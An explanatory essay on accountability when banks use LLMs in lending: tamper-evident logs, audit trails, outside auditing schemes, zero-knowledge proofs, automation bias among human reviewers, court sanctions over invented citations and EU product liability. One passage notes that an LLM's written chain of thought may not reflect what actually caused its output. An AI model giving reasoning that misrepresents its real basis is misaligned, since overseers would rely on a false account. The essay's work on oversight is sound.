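The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulation internationally, suggested keeping similar records in a consultation draft of June 2026. For generative AI, it listed prompt versions, model parameters and the model's chain of thought, which it included "to help explain outputs". Where a vendor controls these, the FSB suggested that the bank use its contract to secure timely information. Storing the chain of thought is cheap, but the experiments with planted hints are a good reason not to treat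 it as evidence of what caused the output.

The bank also has to show that nobody rewrote the record after the complaint. A common method is a hash chain, in which the hash of each entry also covers the hash of the entry before it:

hᵢ = H(entryᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

If someone changes the income in entry 500, the hash of that entry changes, and so does every later one. A bank that controls the whole log could recalculate all these hashes, so it needs to deposit the latest one with an outsider, such as its external auditor, every evening. The chain then proves that the entry is the one the bank made in May, but not that the figure the officer entered was true.

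How long to keep the record depends on who might ask for it. The AI Act's six-month minimum for logs would not cover this applicant's complaint, which arrives after eight months. Regulation B requires American lenders to keep the application and related information for 25 months. Claims for injuries from a defective product can arrive much later.

### Approvals and changes

The entry for 12 May identifies the model version but not why the bank put it into use. In January, *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposed a wider record that covers a model's whole life, from the choice of a base model through fine-tuning (further training for a particular task) and testing to deployment and monitoring. Approvals and waivers go into the same log as the technical events, along with their reasons and scope, so they are not scattered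 across emails.

In one of the paper's scenarios, a customer follows guidance from a bank's mortgage assistant, and the bank's underwriters later find the recommended mortgage unsuitable for the customer's income and risk profile. If the bank had kept only the conversation, it could see that the advice was bad but would struggle to say who should have stopped it. To investigate, it has to know which fine-tuned version was answering in that channel, with which prompt templates and settings, and who had approved its release. It also has to know whether engineers had made an emergency fix, and on whose authority.

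In the proposed design, small pieces of software send events from the tools engineers already use to a store that accepts new entries but no changes to existing ones. Auditors query the store through a separate interface. Ojewale and colleagues built an open-source library that does this and illustrate its use with the invented scenarios. The library is good evidence that a firm can build such an audit trail, but no one has yet tested whether investigators would reach the right conclusion more often with it.

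The vendor holds much of the information, including what data it trained the model on and when it changed the model, while the bank may know only a version number. Ojewale and colleagues propose that both firms use shared identifiers in their logs, so that an investigator can follow a change from one log to the other. This works only if the vendor agrees to keep its log, which the bank can negotiate more easily before signing the contract than after an error.

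### Auditing by vote

*TRUST* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, October 2025) proposes that a network of outside auditors check a model's written reasoning. Software breaks the reasoning into segments and assigns arithmetic to programs, simpler judgements to LLMs and hard ones to people. These auditors submit their votes in hashed form and reveal them later, so none can copy another's vote. A blockchain, a shared ledger that no single participant can rewrite, stores the votes and the outcome. The reasoning is stored elsewhere, and each auditor sees only some of it, which protects the vendor's secrets.

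Auditors earn money for correct votes and risk losing some for wrong ones. In the paper's example, a correct vote earns 6 and a penalised wrong vote loses 8. Auditors with the worst reputation have a 50% chance of being penalised for a wrong vote. An honest person who is wrong 30% of the time earns at least 0.7 × 6 − 0.3 × 0.5 × 8 = 3 per segment on average, while someone who always votes wrongly loses 4.

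Huang and colleagues state that the system gives correct results with up to 30% malicious participants, but the human votes could not achieve this alone. If honest people vote correctly 70% of the time and 30% of the human auditors are malicious, a randomly chosen human vote has a 49% chance (0.7 × 0.7) of being correct. Under simple majority voting, adding more people would make a wrong verdict more likely. With 10% malicious auditors, the chance is 63%, and a majority of five is right about 73% of the time. The design therefore depends heavily on its programs and LLMs, and on the auditors' errors being independent, because auditors who share a misconception will outvote one who doesn't.

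For a bank, the larger difficulty is that the auditors cannot tell from the text whether an unmentioned postcode influenced the refusal. They can confirm that 1,720 divided by 4,000 is 43%, but a fixed program does that without a vote. Sending parts of loan files to anonymous strangers would also be hard to reconcile with customer confidentiality. TRUST seems better suited to a vendor that wants outsiders to test its model's reasoning on public problems.

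### Proving consistency without disclosing the rules

The idea of auditing a decision without seeing everything behind it is older than LLMs. Joshua Kroll and six co-authors made the main legal and technical case for it in "Accountable Algorithms" in 2017. They argued that publishing a program's source code is neither necessary nor sufficient for accountability. Few people can tell from code how it will behave, the published code may not be the code that ran, and disclosure can expose personal data or help people game the rules.

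They proposed that an organisation should instead prove "procedural regularity", meaning that it fixed its rules in advance and applied the same rules to everyone. The lender could do this in three steps:

1. Before it decides any cases, the bank publishes a cryptographic commitment to its lending policy. This works like a sealed envelope: nobody can read the policy, but the bank cannot change it later without detection.
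2. For each applicant, the bank commits to the figures it used and announces the decision.
3. It publishes a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the committed policy produces this decision from these figures without revealing the policy.

An applicant can check that the bank used the right income, and a court or supervisor can order the bank to reveal the rule it sealed beforehand. This removes the suspicion that the bank invented a rule after the decision or applied a different one to this applicant.

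Pauline Kim, a legal scholar, replied the same year that such tools cannot prevent discrimination. Bias often comes from the data and the society behind it, so a rule fixed in advance and applied perfectly can still disadvantage one group. Kim argued that auditors have to examine the outcomes. Kroll and colleagues had acknowledged that consistent procedure does not make a rule fair, and they discussed ways to build fairness requirements into a system, but somebody still has to choose those requirements. A sealed policy is also hard for an applicant to contest, and EU and US laws that give applicants a right to reasons would often force the bank to disclose the relevant part anyway.

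The method suits a fixed lending rule much better than an LLM. A 2024 system called zkLLM can produce zero-knowledge proofs for language models, but it took up to 15 minutes to prove one run of a model with 13 billion parameters. Such a proof could establish whether the vendor ran the version it named, one of the items the auditor had to take on trust, but it would not show that the model's output was correct.

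### How often people catch a machine's errors

Firms often respond to doubts about a system by having a person approve its outputs. Experiments on automation bias give reasons to measure how well this review works.

In a 1999 study by Linda Skitka and colleagues, students monitored gauges in a simulated flight, some with an automated aid that was usually right. Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to flag, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. When the aid recommended a wrong action, students followed the recommendation about 65% of the time, even though the gauges contradicted it.

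More experienced professionals do better, but still not well. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms after showing them suggestions that supposedly came from an AI.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

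A 2025 trial in Pakistan by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues tested the effect with an LLM. All 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. Half received correct advice from ChatGPT on six cases, and half received advice with deliberate errors in three of the six. The first group scored 84.9% for diagnostic accuracy and the second 73.3%. The trial suggests that training alone is a weak remedy, though it does not show how doctors would have done without an LLM, because both groups had one.

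Reviewers also become less alert as errors become rarer. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searched cluttered images for tools. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in 100 did. Searching an image differs from reading a loan file, but the lender should still expect its officers to miss a larger share of the LLM's errors as the LLM improves and makes fewer of them.

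### What it costs to check everything

If the lender decides 10,000 cases a day and an officer needs ten minutes to review each, reviewing them all takes 1,667 hours a day and requires more than 200 officers. At €8 per review, it costs €80,000 a day. If 3% of the proposed decisions are wrong and officers catch 80% of those, they correct 240 errors and miss 60, or 0.6% of all cases. That exceeds the lender's limit of 0.4%, even with every case reviewed. To meet the limit, officers would have to catch about 87% of the errors without introducing any of their own.

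A firm can cut the cost of human review by giving reviewers less time, until the review is only a formality. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the American insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months using an automated system, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the report. A record marked "approved by a doctor" would look the same after 1.2 seconds as after ten minutes, so the sample entry includes the time and the document opened.

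Regulators have voiced similar doubts. In *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, Alexander (May 2026) reported that executives at the Bank of England and the FSB considered overall accountability more important than a human in the loop. By Alexander's account, they think that human oversight of individual outputs is inadequate for managing the risks of generative AI, and that firms must assign responsibility for the integrity of the entire process. In 2022, after surveying 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms, the legal scholar Ben Green concluded that people cannot perform the oversight the policies expect, so the policies provide a false sense of security.

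Five months after the article, the FSB's final guidance of 15 October called for more intensive human oversight in higher-risk uses of AI agents, and for clear triggers that make an agent seek human approval, according to The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026). The FSB also dropped its draft suggestion that firms treat agents as "synthetic employees". The article's position and the FSB's are compatible if reviewers see only selected cases and someone also answers for how the bank selects them.

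### When reviewers are worth keeping

An officer can do things that no check inside the system can, such as phoning the employer about a payslip, noticing a letter that fits no field on the form, or departing from a rule that produces an absurd result. EU data protection law also entitles people to human intervention in certain fully automated decisions. The evidence on automation bias is therefore a reason to design the review carefully, and the research gives some guidance on how.

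Reviewers should form their own view before seeing the LLM's output. In a 2021 experiment with 199 people, Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested designs that force people to think, for example by having them decide before they see the AI's recommendation. These designs reduced over-reliance on the AI more than ordinary explanations did, although participants liked them less. The lender could show an officer the payslip and credit report, ask for the two figures, and only then reveal what the LLM extracted.

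Personal responsibility also helps. Skitka and colleagues found in 2000 that people made fewer automation errors when they had to account for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. The FSB's draft accordingly suggests rewarding reviewers for the quality of their decisions and investigating those who approve every recommendation. It also asks firms to give reviewers the ability, authority and incentive to intervene, all of which an officer lacks if they must clear 200 files a day and need a manager's signature for each override.

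The most direct way to test reviewers is to plant errors. Suppose the lender adds 50 wrong draft refusals to an officer's queue over several months and blocks them from reaching customers. If the officer catches 35, the detection rate is 70%, with a 95% interval of roughly 56% to 81%. The lender can use this rate in its cost calculation instead of assuming that review is perfect. Reviewers may also stay more alert because they see errors more often.

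### The lawyer who signs

American courts have been strict with professionals who sign an LLM's work without checking it. Three decisions from 2025 show how judges divide the blame.

In *Lacey v. State Farm*, two law firms representing a policyholder filed a brief with false citations. One lawyer had drafted an outline with AI tools, including products sold for legal research, and sent it to colleagues who did not know its origin and did not check it. The special master, a retired judge handling part of the case, wrote that the citations had almost persuaded him. He ordered the two firms to pay about $31,100 but imposed no penalty on the individual lawyers.

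In *Johnson v. Dunn*, by contrast, a federal judge in Alabama sanctioned three lawyers but not their firm. One had inserted citations from ChatGPT, and the other two had put their names on the filings without checking. The judge publicly reprimanded all three, removed them from the case and referred them to the state bar. She considered fines too weak a deterrent.

In *Noland v. Land of the Free*, a California appeal court fined a lawyer $10,000 because 21 of the 23 case quotations in the opening brief were invented. The court refused to award costs to the other side, whose lawyers had not noticed the fabrications either.

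The courts differed on whether the firm or the individual should pay, but none accepted the use of a reputable tool as an excuse. Holding lawyers responsible for citations is fair because anyone can look one up in a minute. It is less fair to blame an employee for signing off decisions that nobody could check in the time allowed. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when a system that others control fails. An officer with 30 seconds per file can do little to protect the applicant, but the bank can still blame the officer for errors.

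### Product liability in the EU

EU Directive 2024/2853, which updates product liability rules from 1985, counts software, including AI, as a product. It makes the manufacturer liable for harm from a defect even if the manufacturer was not negligent. Member states had to write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date.

National law was not ready everywhere. Germany's new act took effect on 9 December (Hesse, 2026, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*). In Austria, consultation on a draft ended on 12 November, but parliament still had no government bill on 4 December (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*). A directive generally does not bind private companies until a state has transposed it, so an injured Austrian would have to rely on the old law for now. Courts must interpret that law in line with the directive as far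 as possible.

Whether the directive applies depends more on the kind of harm than on the kind of technology. It covers death, injury, damage to private property and loss of private data. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) notes that a firm selling an AI agent under its own brand is liable for harm to people but not for lost money. A wrongly refused borrower therefore has no claim under the directive, and neither would an airline passenger in Jake Moffatt's position.

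Suppose an insulin app's LLM misrecords the blood sugar of a patient in Germany, and the resulting overdose puts the patient in hospital. The company that sells the app is liable if the court finds the app defective, and the supplier of the LLM may also be liable as the maker of a defective component. Neither can exclude this liability in the terms of use. As Januschewsky notes, the manufacturer is also liable for faulty updates and missing security updates while it controls the software. In some states, a manufacturer can escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the knowledge available at the time, but that defence looks unlikely to succeed for hallucination, which is well known.

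The outcome of such a case can depend on records. If the patient presents a plausible claim, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company does not, the court presumes that the product was defective. The right to compensation generally expires ten years after the product reached the market, or 25 years if the injury was slow to appear. A company that deletes its logs after six months could therefore lose a case that those logs might have helped it win.

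The European Commission also proposed a directive on AI liability that would have made it easier to sue over an AI system under national fault rules, but withdrew it in 2025. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) discusses the gaps this left, including the difficulty of assigning responsibility along a chain of suppliers. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that members of the European Parliament were split in October over whether to revive such rules. For now, someone who loses money because of a wrong answer has to rely on contract, negligence, consumer protection or discrimination law.

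### Dividing responsibility for a refusal

The bank is accountable to the applicant for its lending decision, whichever component failed. The FSB's draft applies the same principle to supervision, where firms and individuals "retain ultimate accountability" even if machines do most of the monitoring. Who is responsible within the bank, and between the bank and its suppliers, depends on the error.

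| What went wrong | Who answers inside the bank | Possible claim against a supplier |
|---|---|---|
| The LLM misread the payslip | The owner of the system, and the officer if there was a fair chance to notice | Yes, if the contract promised a level of accuracy |
| The policy model used 35% instead of 40% | Whoever approved the translation | Yes, if a consultant wrote it |
| The vendor changed the model without warning | Whoever manages the contract | Yes, if the contract required notice |
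| The 40% limit unlawfully disadvantages a group | The executive who approved the policy | Unlikely |
| The applicant forged the payslip | Perhaps nobody, if the bank took reasonable care | No |

A mistranslated rule affects every applicant, so firms should give more attention than they usually do to the person who approves the rules. The bank should record who compared the formal rule with the written policy, which test cases they ran and what they decided about unclear passages. The approver needs authority over the policy and help from someone who can read the logic.

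Model vendors usually limit their liability by contract. The FSB's draft mentions warranties, in which a vendor promises a certain quality, and indemnities, in which it agrees to cover certain losses. These can repay the bank, but the bank keeps its duties. People outside the contract can still bring claims against the vendor. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court in California ruled in 2024 that a job applicant could proceed with a discrimination claim against Workday, which supplied screening software to employers, on the theory that it had acted as their agent. The court did not decide whether Workday had discriminated.

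### What a formal certificate proves in a dispute

Suppose the bank answers the January complaint with a certificate containing the solver's proof, the two figures, the rule version and a hash that the bank's external auditor has held since May. The certificate proves that the refusal followed from those figures under that rule, and that the bank has not altered the record since then. A court-appointed expert can confirm both without trusting the LLM or the bank. American federal courts have rules for authenticating copied data by its hash, so the bank should have little trouble getting the record admitted.

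The applicant says that the income figure was wrong, and the certificate does not prove whether it was right. If the payslip was out of date, the dispute is about whether the bank should have asked for a newer one. The certificate does help narrow the dispute, since nobody has to argue about the arithmetic or which policy applied.

How a formal check affects blame depends on the legal claim. Where the applicant has to prove negligence, the check is evidence of care, which Air Canada failed to provide for its chatbot. It would be stronger evidence alongside test results for the step that reads the payslip, where errors are more likely. Under strict product liability, care is no defence, but proof that the dosing rules worked correctly could help the app's maker trace the fault to the LLM and recover money from the LLM's supplier. In a discrimination case, proof that the bank applied its limit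 to everyone may only confirm that the limit caused the disadvantage.

A certificate can also harm the firm that relies on it. If the policy model contained the wrong limit, the log records the rule, the date it was approved and every applicant the bank refused because of it, so one complaint could lead to 5,000. Some firms are therefore reluctant to keep detailed records. But the bank can use the same records to find and compensate those applicants before they sue, and a supervisor is likely to judge a bank more harshly if it cannot identify the people it wronged.
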